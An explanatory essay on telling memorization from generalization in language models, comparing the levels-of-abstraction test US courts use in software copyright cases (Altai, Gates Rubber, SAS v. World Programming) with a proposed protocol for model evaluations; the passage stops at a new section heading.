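# Measuring Memorization and Abstraction in AI Models at Several Levels of Generality

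## What it means for a model to memorize, paraphrase or generalize

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts well how the documents in a very large collection continue. Those numbers then hold both specific content, such as a passage from a novel or a person's phone number, and general knowledge, such as English spelling rules or a method of addition. Researchers, courts and companies have reasons to tell the two apart, but this is hard because a model's output can resemble a training document in its words, in its plot, or only in the idea behind it, and each kind of resemblance can have more than one cause.

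In V. S. Vernon Jones's public-domain 1912 translation of Aesop's *The Crow and the Pitcher*, a thirsty crow cannot reach the water at the bottom of a pitcher. She drops in pebbles, and with each one "the water rose a little higher until at last it reached the brim", so she can drink. The five invented outputs below each show one level at which a model might reuse this passage.

| Level | Output |
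|---|---|
| Exact wording | "the water rose a little higher until at last it reached the brim" |
| Near-exact wording | "the water rose a bit higher until at last it came to the brim" |
| Paraphrase | "Every stone she let fall lifted the surface, and in the end the jug was full to the top." |
| Structure | "A mouse found oil in a lamp, too deep to lick. She dropped in glass beads until the oil stood at the lip, and then she drank." |
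| Idea or rule | "Twenty stones of 10 cubic centimetres each, all under water, raise the level in a straight-sided jar with a 50-square-centimetre base by 4 centimetres." |

A model can reproduce the same fact at any of these levels. The fact that the crow used pebbles stays the same however the fable is reworded, and a model could state it in a quiz answer that shares no phrase with the fable. For this reason, *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorization, treats factual memorization separately. It reports that models very often learn facts without memorizing any document verbatim.

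Of the five outputs, the exact one is the most obvious evidence that the model memorized Jones's text, but the user might have pasted the sentence into the prompt. The first ten of its thirteen words also appear in the same order in a version from *The Aesop for Children*, reprinted on the website Fables of Aesop, which then departs from Jones ("was near enough so he could drink"). A model that produced those ten words could have learned them from either book. The paraphrase is weaker evidence, since it fits Jones, *The Aesop for Children* and the differently worded 1867 text in the Lit2Go copy of *The Crow and the Pitcher* about equally well. The calculation with the jar looks like understanding, but it might be a line from a physics workbook.

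A match at some level is a relation between two texts, while memorization is a property of the model. Inferring memorization from a match therefore takes some knowledge of how a model produces text.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Developers use documents, called *training data*, to adjust the model's numbers, called *weights*. Given a prompt, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright for lawyers, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which would put most of the probability on "time" after the prompt "once upon a". A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the prompt, and the model repeats the computation.

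The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Suppose the prompt ends with "until at last it". The model gives "reached" a probability of 0.6. After "reached" it gives "the" 0.9, and after "reached the" it gives "brim" 0.4. Then

P("reached the brim") = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.216.

The text a user receives depends on how the procedure picks each token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. If "top" has a probability of 0.5 and "brim" has 0.4, greedy decoding produces "reached the top" every time. *Sampling*, which most products use, draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "reached the brim" turns up in about 22 of every 100 attempts.

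A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of only about 0.5%. They tested Llama 1 30B, which Meta had trained on *The Great Gatsby*, with the opening of a quotation from the novel, and found that it would produce the rest verbatim about 35% of the time. Someone with the right prompt would need fewer than three tries on average. A probability that high for a long, distinctive passage is hard to explain unless the passage is in the weights.

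### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorization", "regurgitation" and "extraction" loosely, and the confusion has been central to lawsuits. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has *memorized* a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user deliberately causes. Memorization happens during training and does not require the model to output the copy, because the definition covers reconstruction by any means, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

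The difference matters in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper filed 127 pages of examples in which GPT-4, given the opening sentences of articles, continued with long stretches of the originals, as Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the system to get them. The economist Tyler Cowen went further, joking that the same articles could be found on a toothpick, given sufficiently exact instructions for measuring it.

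Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the toothpick contributes no information about the article, which is all in the measuring instructions, whereas GPT-4 supplied text that its prompts did not contain. This seems right, and it gives us a usable test. We can subtract what the prompt provided from the output and look at what remains. They applied this test to ChatGPT by asking it to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody about spices that they had written themselves. ChatGPT repeated both equally well, so its success with the monologue is not evidence that it had memorized it, though it may well have.

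Their definition is strict about wording, though. They class computer-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford as generalization because no training image shows that scene, although anyone would recognize the character. This definition is too narrow for studying paraphrase or plot, since a model could hold the whole plot of a particular novel without being able to reproduce a page of it. A definition that covers all five levels must be wider. It should count as memorization any information about a particular training text that the model holds beyond what general knowledge of such texts would supply.

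Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *How much do language models memorize?*. Their example is a training document that contains the question of what 2 to the power of 100 is, along with the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces all 31 digits correctly may have stored them or done the multiplication, and the output alone doesn't show which. They therefore count only the information that a reference model, standing in for general knowledge, does not already provide. If such a reference gave "reached the brim" a probability of 0.027, the model above would give it eight times that probability, and by their measure would have memorized log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the phrase. The result depends on the baseline, which other researchers set with *controls*, comparable texts that the training data cannot have contained.

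### Why memorized text may never appear

A model can memorize a text and still be very unlikely to output it, often because the text's probability is too low. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, compared the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigns to a later book by the same author, published after the model's training data ends. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but it would output only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorized passages have probabilities around 10⁻²¹, still higher than any the model assigns to the later book's own prose. Seeing one of them would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

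In other cases, a model has memorized a text but nobody has found a prompt that produces it. In late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, including training data unrelated to the word. OpenAI had previously claimed that its training methods prevented this. As Cooper and Grimmelmann put it, the model had memorized the data all along, and the researchers found a way to get it out. A company can also filter out outputs that match protected works without changing the model's weights. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized it.

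### Generalization and abstraction

*Generalization* is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. The calculation with the stones is an example if no training document had that jar and those stones. An *abstraction* is a pattern that leaves out the details of the examples it came from, in this case that a sunken object pushes aside its own volume of water. We can observe generalization in a model's behaviour, and an abstraction inside the model may explain it.

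*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, distinguishes between an algorithm that a model holds as a description of steps and one that it carries out. For example, a model might state the displacement rule perfectly but still give the wrong answer about the jar.

AI companies have argued in court that their models learn only "patterns" or "statistical correlations". Cooper and Grimmelmann think the word "pattern" is too broad to settle whether a model has memorized something. It covers the fact that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide, but also the fact that "regarded" comes straight after "widely" in the opening sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that has learned enough patterns of the second kind contains the book. They place memorization at one end of a continuum of ways to learn, and think that where to draw a line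 on it is partly a matter of choice.

A model can both memorize and generalize, much as an English speaker needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also has to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a mathematical version of this situation in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A hidden rule determines most of the training labels, and the rest are random, so the learner can reproduce them only by memorizing them. They score the learner on recalling the random labels and on applying the rule to new inputs. With enough spare capacity, a single learner can do both, although some settings that help it apply the rule make recall worse.

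Experiments with small networks also show that a model can memorize and generalize at the same time. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with some of the answers deliberately made wrong. Large enough networks reproduced the wrong answers and still got nearly all unseen sums right. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that with about 80% of the labels wrong, networks could still recover the correct rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it in their outputs. A model's outputs can therefore fail to reveal a rule it has learned, just as they can fail to reveal a text it has memorized.

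Memorization and generalization compete to some extent for a model's capacity. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. In their experiments, models memorized individual texts until they reached that capacity, and with still larger datasets they memorized less as general patterns took over. This capacity limits how much a model can memorize in total, but the same weights can hold both a particular text and the general rule behind it, such as Jones's sentence about the crow and the rule that makes the pebbles work. Memorization is also not just a symptom of *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training set at the expense of new cases. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that language models memorize passages even after massive deduplication of the training data, and that memorizing rare examples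 can help a model with other rare cases.

### Who needs the measurement

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), which sorts memorized text into three types, observes that researchers study memorization for different reasons and end up defining it in different, sometimes contradictory ways. Three kinds of user matter most here.

To judge copying, one must determine whether a model or its output has taken something protected from a particular work. This can include plot or program design as well as wording, and US courts compare software at several levels of abstraction to decide the question. Memorization alone does not settle it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a "copy", in copyright law's sense, of what it has memorized, but they leave open whether that copy infringes. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) likewise argues that proving memorization, a technical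 property, is different from proving copying in law.

Someone protecting personal data asks whether anyone could get a fact about a real person out of the model, in any wording. Someone testing ability worries that a correct answer came from a stored copy of the test question, and wants to know whether the model would also solve an unpublished problem.

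## How courts compare software at successive levels of abstraction

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The Copyright Act also excludes processes, systems, methods of operation and discoveries. The Supreme Court drew much the same line in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Selden's book explained a bookkeeping system, and the Court held that his copyright gave him no control over the system or the ruled ledger sheets needed to use it.

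The rule is simple to apply when someone photocopies a page, but much harder when someone takes a plot, or the design of a program, and replaces every word. American judges first faced this problem with plays and films. In the Second Circuit's *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al* (1930), the author of the play *Abie's Irish Rose* sued over the film *The Cohens and The Kellys*. Both works had a quarrel between a Jewish father and an Irish father, a marriage between their children, and a reconciliation, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation*. Judge Learned Hand, writing for this federal appeals court in New York, found the film too unlike the play to infringe.

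Hand thought that copyright had to reach beyond exact words, or a plagiarist could "escape by immaterial variations". But anyone can describe a work in "patterns of increasing generality" by leaving out more and more of the plot, until only its subject or its title remains. Protection has to stop somewhere in that series, because otherwise the author would own the idea. For example, Aesop's fable of the crow matches the invented story of the mouse with the glass beads if the fable is described as "a thirsty animal raises a liquid by dropping things into it", but not if it is described as "a crow drops pebbles into a pitcher". Hand offered no rule for choosing between such descriptions, and wrote that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." His court, the Second Circuit, quoted this remark 62 years later in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*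 (1992), which set out the three-step test for software.

*Silent Similarity* (Litman, 2015) argues that lawyers cite *Nichols* constantly but do not understand it well. Most of the early cases were about how a work made only of pictures could infringe one made only of words. A silent film shares no sentences with a script, so judges had to compare the two at a more general level.

### One idea per program

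Courts faced the same problem with software because Congress had classed computer programs as literary works. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the Third Circuit appeals court considered a program for running a dental laboratory. The defendant had copied the program's organization but not its code. The court treated the program's purpose, "the efficient management of a dental laboratory", as its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Many different designs could serve that purpose, so nearly all of this program's design counted as protected expression.

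A program consists of smaller programs, each with its own purpose. One part of a ledger program might only update the list of unpaid bills, and that purpose is an idea too. Under *Whelan*, the first company to use such a part could stop others from using it. The Second Circuit rejected the approach for this reason and because *Whelan* rewarded the effort of designing software. The Supreme Court had since held in *Feist*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, that effort alone earns no copyright.

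In *The Gates Rubber Co. v. Bando Chemical Industries Ltd* (1993), the Tenth Circuit still found some merit in *Whelan*. The judges noted that *Whelan*'s rule becomes much narrower, and useful, once a court accepts that a program can contain several ideas. They also agreed with *Whelan* that copyright can cover a program's structure.

### What Altai copied and what it rewrote

Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframe computers. Each computer used one of three operating systems, and a program written for one would not normally run on another. The company therefore put all the code that dealt with the operating system into a component called ADAPTER. The rest of CA-SCHEDULER sent its requests to ADAPTER, which translated them for the computer's operating system.

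Altai, a competitor, wanted its own scheduling program to run on a second operating system. It hired Claude Arney, a Computer Associates programmer, who broke his employment agreements by bringing copies of ADAPTER's *source code*, the text that programmers write. Arney persuaded his friend James Williams at Altai that its program needed an interface component, without telling him where the idea came from. He then used the ADAPTER code to write one, called OSCAR. About 30% of the first version, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER.

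Computer Associates learned of this in 1988 and sued. Williams asked Arney which sections he had copied, avoided looking at ADAPTER's code himself, and started a rewrite. Eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4 spent about six months writing new code from a description of the operating-system services the scheduling program needed. Altai kept Arney out of the project and locked away his copy of the code. The programmers finished OSCAR 3.5 in November 1989.

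Altai accepted liability for OSCAR 3.4, which cost it $364,444, so the copyright appeal concerned only the rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5. Computer Associates argued that it still had ADAPTER's structure, even without the copied code. *Abstraction, Filtration, Comparison*, a chapter of computer scientist Lee Hollaar's treatise on Digital Law Online, calls the resemblance unsurprising because the new team worked from OSCAR's functional specifications.

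### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

In the abstraction step, a court works backward through the design of the program that the defendant allegedly copied. It starts with the individual instructions, which programmers group into *modules*. It then replaces the instructions in each small module with a statement of what the module does, such as "update the list of unpaid bills". It does the same for larger modules, until only the purpose of the whole program remains.

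In the filtration step, the court goes through the parts at each level and removes what copyright does not protect. Besides ideas themselves, the Second Circuit named three kinds of material to remove:

- **Elements that efficiency dictates.** Under the *merger* doctrine, if there is essentially only one way to express an idea, anyone may copy that expression. There may be countless ways to program a task in theory, but only one or two that are efficient.
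- **Elements that external factors dictate.** Copyright does not protect stock elements, or *scènes à faire*. An earlier case concerned several works about the Hindenburg airship disaster, and German beer halls and "Heil Hitler" greetings in more than one of them did not count, because they are standard in stories set in Nazi Germany. A programmer's equivalents include the computer's specifications, compatibility with other programs, and common programming practice.
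- **Elements from the public domain.** One author cannot claim these by including them in a copyrighted program.

The judges excluded efficient designs from the comparison for two reasons. The first was copyright policy, since protecting these designs would give one company a monopoly on an idea. The second was that a shared efficient design is poor evidence of copying, because programmers who all want efficiency may arrive at it independently. That reason also applies to any other inference from similarity to copying, including one about a language model.

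The court then compares the defendant's program with whatever remains after filtering, which the judges called the "golden nugget". It asks whether the defendant copied any of this material, and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole. Lawyers call protection *thick* when an author had many free choices, as a novelist does, and *thin* when so few original choices remain after filtering that only a very close copy would infringe. The judges contrasted a telling of Humpty Dumpty's fall with a recipe for scrambled eggs, and thought that programs are closer than artistic works to the line between idea and expression.

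The trial judge, George Pratt, compared OSCAR 3.5 with ADAPTER at five levels, from object code (the zeros and ones that the machine runs) up to the general outline. The appeals court agreed with his findings.

| Level | Similarity to ADAPTER | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Object code and source code | Virtually no identical lines after the rewrite | Nothing to compare |
| Parameter lists (the information that modules exchange) and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) | A few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER; the rest were functional or in the public domain | Too small a part of the program, and the evidence was unpersuasive |
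| Services required from the operating system | The lists overlapped | Filtered out, because the operating system and the application determined them |
| General outline | The organizational charts were similar | Filtered out, because they were simple and obvious to anyone who knew what the programs did |

Pratt had filtered OSCAR, the suspected copy. The appeals court's one correction was that courts should filter the original instead. A defendant's program may contain a lot of material unrelated to the plaintiff's, so starting with it wastes time and may lead a court to overlook a small theft of something vital to the original.

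Altai won on OSCAR 3.5, even though the program's plan of having a separate interface component came from ADAPTER, through Arney. Copyright does not cover such a plan, but trade-secret law might. In June 1992 the appeals court upheld Pratt's ruling that federal copyright law displaced Computer Associates' trade-secret claims. In December the court replaced that opinion with an amended one, sending the claims back for trial and saying that OSCAR 3.5 might still contain many of the company's secrets. Effross (1993), in *Assaying Computer Associates v. Altai*, points out that the amendment did not change the three-step test.

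### Six levels and two questions

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted the test in *Gates Rubber* and described the levels more fully. Gates made industrial belts, and its sales staff used a program, Design Flex, to calculate the right belt for a customer's machine. Steven Piderit, a Gates employee, moved to a competitor, Bando, and produced a similar program, Chauffeur. The judges wrote that a court can often divide a program into at least six levels. The examples below are invented for a program of this kind.

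| Level | Illustration | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Choose a belt for a machine | Never protected |
| Structure or architecture | Read the measurements, calculate the load, then search the catalogue | Varies from program to program |
| Modules | The part that calculates the load | The basic function is almost never protected |
| Algorithms and data structures | The exact steps of the calculation, and the layout of a catalogue entry | Often includes unprotected processes and facts |
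| Source code | The instructions as the programmer typed them | Almost always protected, apart from merged and stock elements |
| Object code | The same instructions in zeros and ones | As for source code |

Gates had spent thousands of hours on tests to find the constants that Design Flex used in its formulas. The trial judge relied heavily on the presence of the same constants in Chauffeur. The appeals court held that the constants were facts about belts, which Gates had discovered rather than created, and so should be filtered out. It set aside the finding of infringement and told the trial judge to redo the analysis. But it called Bando's use of the constants strong evidence of copying, and it upheld the ruling that the constants were trade secrets and that Bando had misappropriated them.

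The two programs also shared errors. Both would try to compute a maximum distance smaller than the minimum, even though both identified this as impossible. Both jumped to the wrong menu if the cursor was over a certain character. Shared mistakes can be excellent evidence of copying, because no practical need explains them, but copyright does not protect a mistake as such. One expert also disputed the evidence in this case, testifying that the errors had different causes in the two programs.

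The judges therefore separated the question of whether the defendant copied anything from the question of whether copyright protects what the defendant copied. To decide whether copying occurred, they recommended comparing the whole programs before filtering, since a court that first discards unprotected material may lose its best evidence. This is consistent with what the *Altai* judges said about efficient designs. An efficient design and a secret constant are both unprotected, but only the constant is good evidence of copying. Which similarities to discard depends on the question, and someone testing whether a model has memorized a text would want to keep the constant.

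### Advice from five computer scientists

Neither opinion gives an expert witness much practical help. In 1998 five computer scientists, including Hollaar and Randall Davis, proposed a procedure for experts in a brief to the Second Circuit in *Harbor Software v. Applied Systems*. Pratt had appointed Davis, an MIT professor, as the court's expert in *Altai*. The case settled before the Second Circuit ruled, so no court adopted the procedure, but Digital Law Online's *Applying The AFC Test* reprints much of it.

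They advised working only on the part of the plaintiff's program that the defendant allegedly took, unless the program was small, because describing a whole commercial program at every level would overwhelm the court. The plaintiff's expert has to see the defendant's code to identify that part, but might then "mine" the code for resemblances and describe the plaintiff's program to emphasize them. The five thought that some difficulty of this kind was unavoidable, and expected manufactured claims to become evident during filtration.

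The plaintiff's expert then describes the relevant code at several levels. The defendant can inspect the plaintiff's entire program to check those descriptions for errors and omissions. The court filters the plaintiff's descriptions without looking at the defendant's code. If nothing protectable remains, the case is over. Otherwise, the plaintiff must identify the exact lines of the defendant's program that contain the protectable material, even when the claim is about structure. The defendant's expert then describes the defendant's program, and the comparison can begin.

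The scientists recommended this order mainly because it saves work. The court also decides which features are ordinary before it knows which ones match, so the matches are less likely to influence that decision. They still could, because the plaintiff's expert has already seen both programs.

They also say that each description should state exactly which behaviour it covers, and that each of its components should refer to a more detailed description or to actual code. A description should be complete at its level, but experts need not detail further the parts that do not matter to the case. Both sides should use the same drawing conventions, so that an accident of layout, such as which box is on the left, does not look like a similarity. Each side should describe its own code, because the work involves "many judgment calls". In *Harbor Software* the trial court apparently let the plaintiff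 prepare the descriptions of both programs.

### Disputes over levels, arrangement and experts

The choice of levels can decide a case. In *Whelan*, the judges stated the program's idea only at the most general level, which made almost the whole design protectable. Pratt used five levels, and the Tenth Circuit listed six but declined to require them. The five scientists wanted separate accounts of a program's sequence of operations, its data and the organization of its text, which do not form a single hierarchy.

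The Tenth Circuit treats the levels as a tool for organizing the filtration and holds that they do not themselves determine what copyright protects. The choice of levels still matters, because a court cannot filter or compare a feature that nobody has described. The *Harbor Software* brief proposes that both sides give technical reasons for their choices, and that the court consider appointing a neutral expert if they still disagree. This would make the choice easier to challenge, but someone would still have to make it. *Brief Amicus Curiae of Copyright Law Professors* (Samuelson, 1995) argues that successive abstraction is not the only way to judge infringement of software.

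Another objection is that filtering piece by piece can remove everything original about a work. A novelist can hold copyright in a novel without owning any of its individual words. *Feist* likewise allows copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, though not in the facts themselves. As Digital Law Online points out, a court that begins by filtering out all the facts has no arrangement left to consider. Hollaar therefore suggests looking at overall similarity first.

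The test can also account for the arrangement of unprotected parts if the court looks for it at the right level. An operating system dictates how a program must call each system function, so no single call is protected. But a programmer may have selected and ordered the calls in an original way, and a court can consider that choice when it examines the program's overall organization. This seems to me a good answer in principle, but it works only if somebody identifies the arrangement before the court filters out its parts.

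Experts also disagree with each other. In cases about novels or music, the Second Circuit leaves the final judgment of similarity to ordinary observers, without expert help. Effross notes that readers of a book can see every level of its structure, from phrases to themes, whereas most users of a program never see its code. The *Altai* judges therefore let trial courts decide how much expert evidence to use on software. Judge Jon Newman, who was on the *Harbor Software* panel, later wrote that he wanted experts to give reasons specific to software, because their confidence and credentials did not persuade him. Above all, he wanted to know whether programmers could write many different source codes to perform the same function or only a few.

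### Who has to do the filtering

In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), SAS lost its copyright claim at the Federal Circuit because its expert refused to filter out unprotectable elements. SAS sells software for statistical analysis, and World Programming built a competing system that runs programs written in the SAS language. By the time of the appeal, SAS no longer claimed that World Programming had copied any code. It claimed copyright in its "Input Formats", the vocabulary and syntax that users type, and its "Output Designs", the form in which results appear.

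The trial judge held a special hearing on what copyright protected, before any jury could compare the two systems. The burden of proof moved between the parties in three stages:

1. SAS had to show that it held a valid copyright and that World Programming had copied from its system. Its registrations and its evidence of copying were enough.
2. World Programming had to show that the copied material was unprotected. It produced evidence that many of the formats and designs were the same, or nearly the same, as in a 1976 version of SAS that was in the public domain. Its expert also pointed to facts, mathematical methods, stock elements and conventional tables and graphs.
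3. SAS then had to identify precisely which of the copied elements copyright still protected.

SAS instead argued that its system as a whole was creative, and its expert filtered out nothing. The judge excluded the expert's evidence and dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority said that the scope of protection is "not constant" across literary works and may also vary among the elements of a single work, so a registration could not establish that every element was protected. Showing that other designs had been possible was not enough either.

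Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that the test exists to judge infringement and that the majority had wrongly used it to decide whether SAS's programs were copyrightable at all. She thought that an original combination of ordinary parts deserved protection, and that the law put the burden of disproving it on World Programming. She also questioned the evidence that had shifted the burden to SAS. World Programming's expert admitted that he had not tried to list all the stock elements in the system, and SAS said its rival had copied 45 years of additions to the 1976 version. Fifty-four computer scientists supported World Programming in one brief, and three supported SAS in another. Crouch (2023), in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*, called the decision controversial.

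The majority and the dissent were closer on arrangement than they appear. The majority accepted that copyright can sometimes protect a selection and arrangement of unprotected parts, but found that SAS had offered no evidence about its own. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company could reach the comparison step by documenting its arrangement in detail and explaining what was original about it.

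## Choosing the levels and the filter for a model evaluation

An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorized a text can follow the same steps as the judges in *Altai*: describe the text at several levels, filter out what anyone would have written, and compare the rest with the model's output. Some parts of this method transfer directly, but others rely on features of a lawsuit that a model evaluation lacks.

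| Feature of the legal test | Does it carry over? | What an evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Several levels of comparison | Yes | Scores wording, paraphrase and structure separately, since a model can reuse one without the others |
| Filtering before comparing | Yes | Decides which features of the text are ordinary before seeing any output |
| A complete description at each level | Yes | Lists all the text's features at that level, including any that the output may lack |
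| Two fixed works | No | Fixes the prompts, the decoding method and the number of attempts, and reports how often a match occurs |
| A filter based on legal policy | No | Removes what a model would probably have produced without training on the text |

An incomplete description can produce a misleading score. Suppose a novel has forty plot events and a model's story shares four of them. An evaluator who lists only those four scores the match at 100%, while one who lists all forty scores it at 10%.

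ADAPTER and OSCAR stayed the same throughout the *Altai* trial, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an evaluator runs 10,000 prompts and publishes only the one output that resembles the novel, readers cannot tell whether the model does this often or almost never. The evaluator therefore has to measure how often such outputs occur, which depends on the prompts and on how the decoding procedure picks tokens.

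Courts and evaluators also filter for different reasons. Copyright law excludes a telephone number because everyone should be free to use facts, even though two people would almost never write down the same ten digits by chance. For an evaluator, that improbability makes the number good evidence that the model learned it from a particular text.

### The filter depends on the question

Before removing anything, an evaluator has to decide what the result is for:

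- For copyright, remove facts and ideas.
- For privacy, keep facts about people, in whatever wording they appear.
- For capability, credit the general rule and discount recall of the particular test item.

If a model states a real patient's diagnosis in new words, a copyright filter removes everything that could be compared, but in a privacy evaluation the same output is a serious leak.

A copyright evaluation needs two filters, one for probability and one for legal protection. In the *Feist* case, the telephone company Rural had put fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers, and Feist copied four of them. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, note that most courts treat invented facts like real ones, so copyright does not protect the listings. Yet the listings are close to conclusive evidence that Feist used Rural's directory. An evaluator should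 therefore filter by probability first, to test whether the model memorized the text, and then apply the legal filter to test whether copyright protects anything it memorized. Applying the legal filter first would discard the best evidence, as the *Gates Rubber* judges warned.

### A protocol to write before running the model

Unlike the plaintiff's expert in a software lawsuit, an evaluator can describe the original before seeing the suspected copy, because the outputs do not exist until someone runs the model. The evaluator should complete the protocol before that run. Otherwise, they can pick whichever of the five levels happens to show a match. If each level independently had a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

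A protocol needs six entries:

1. The claim. "The model memorized Jones's 1912 version of the crow fable" is a different claim from "the model knows the crow fable", which training on any version could explain.
2. The unit, such as a passage, a book, a function in a program or a test item. If a model has memorized three pages of a 300-page novel, the match is 1% for the book and 100% for those pages.
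3. The levels that the claim covers, with a list of the text's features at each one.
4. The filter. As the appeals court required in *Altai*, the evaluator should filter the original and not the suspected copy, especially since a model's possible outputs are practically endless.
5. The similarity measure at each level, together with the prompts, the decoding method and the number of attempts.
6. The result that would count against the claim.

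For the claim about Jones's fable, the middle entries might look like this:

| Level | Similarity measure | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Longest run of words identical to Jones's | Runs that other versions share, such as the ten words also found in *The Aesop for Children* |
| Near-exact wording | Share of Jones's words that appear in the same order | Stock phrases, and wording close to that of other versions |
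| Paraphrase | Share of Jones's statements that the output restates, according to readers who do not know which version is under test | Statements that other versions also make |
| Structure | Share of Jones's plot events that appear in the same order | Nearly everything, since the plot is much older than Jones |
| Idea or rule | None | Everything |

At the level of structure, almost nothing specific to Jones passes the filter, so this test would not detect a model that had learned the plot from Jones alone. The evaluator should record that the level was untestable, not that the test found no memorization. For a recent novel with an unusual plot, structure might be the most informative level.

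A failed extraction is only weak evidence against a claim of memorization. But an evaluator can test the narrower claim that at least one output in 1,000 contains a particular sentence of Jones's. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 3,000 independent attempts would all miss only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 3,000 misses would be good evidence against the claim. For much rarer outputs, the evaluator has to read the model's probabilities directly and compare them with a threshold set from controls.

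The evaluator should also record what information the prompts supplied. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, by Adi Haviv and colleagues, recommends reporting any prior knowledge behind an extraction, such as access to the training data, and checking whether the similarity persists across varied prompts. A match that appears only when the prompt quotes half the passage is weak evidence of what ordinary users will see, but it may still be excellent evidence of memorization if the evaluator scores only the other half.

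### Measuring what a copier saves

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia wanted to give courts a number for the comparison step. The plaintiff writes the shortest computer program she can that outputs the suspected copy, y, with the original, x, to work from. The defendant writes the shortest program that outputs y without the protected parts of x. Both programs can use background material b free of charge. It includes facts, public-domain works and the unprotected parts of x and y. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. Then

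similarity = cost(y, given b) − cost(y, given b and x).

For example, if a chapter takes 50,000 bits to produce without the original and 2,000 bits with it, the original saves the copier 48,000 bits. If the original doesn't help, the similarity is zero. Running for a million steps adds about 20 bits to a program's total, which penalizes programs that find the text by trying every possibility.

This scheme needs no special rule for the merger doctrine. If an idea has only eight sensible wordings, a program can generate all eight and choose one with a 3-bit number, so copying one saves very little. Scheffler and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a case about jewelled bee pins. Even if the defendants had arranged the jewels exactly as the plaintiff did, they would have saved at most the length of a short program for packing jewels onto a bee.

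They report that their measure agrees with the courts in every case they examined, including *Baker*, *Feist* and *Altai*. However, they estimated the costs from what the judges had already found, without writing the programs. For *Altai*, they put everything that compatibility required into the background and assumed, following the court, that the rest of ADAPTER would not help anyone write OSCAR. These choices lead directly to a similarity near zero. The agreement shows that the scheme can express these rulings, but it is weak evidence that the scheme would have predicted them.

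No general method can find the shortest program, so the parties would have to rely on the shortest ones they could write. They must also agree on the background beforehand, although that was the main dispute in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. In a long work, a small reduction in program length can be negligible next to the total, so the plaintiff has to narrow the claim to the part that the defendant allegedly copied. The scheme also excludes programs that make random choices.

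Scheffler and colleagues considered measuring copying with probabilities instead, but rejected this because courts have two actual texts and no distribution of the texts that someone might have written. A language model supplies such a distribution. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to specify, so "reached the brim" takes 2.2 bits at a probability of 0.216 and 5.2 bits at 0.027. The difference is the 3 bits of memorization calculated earlier for the same phrase. An evaluator can therefore measure the saving in bits without writing any programs, if the baseline is good.

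Definitions that rely on such a baseline can still fail when users try many prompts. One of them, *near access-freeness*, compares a model with another that never had access to the protected work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that a model can meet this definition and still let a user who knows nothing about the training data get verbatim copies. It proposes instead to consider how the same user would behave in a "clean room", without access to the work, like the programmers who rewrote OSCAR. This protects only users who do not themselves induce the copying. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they take prompts from the text under test, because those prompts may cause some of the resemblance.

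### Handing the filter to a model

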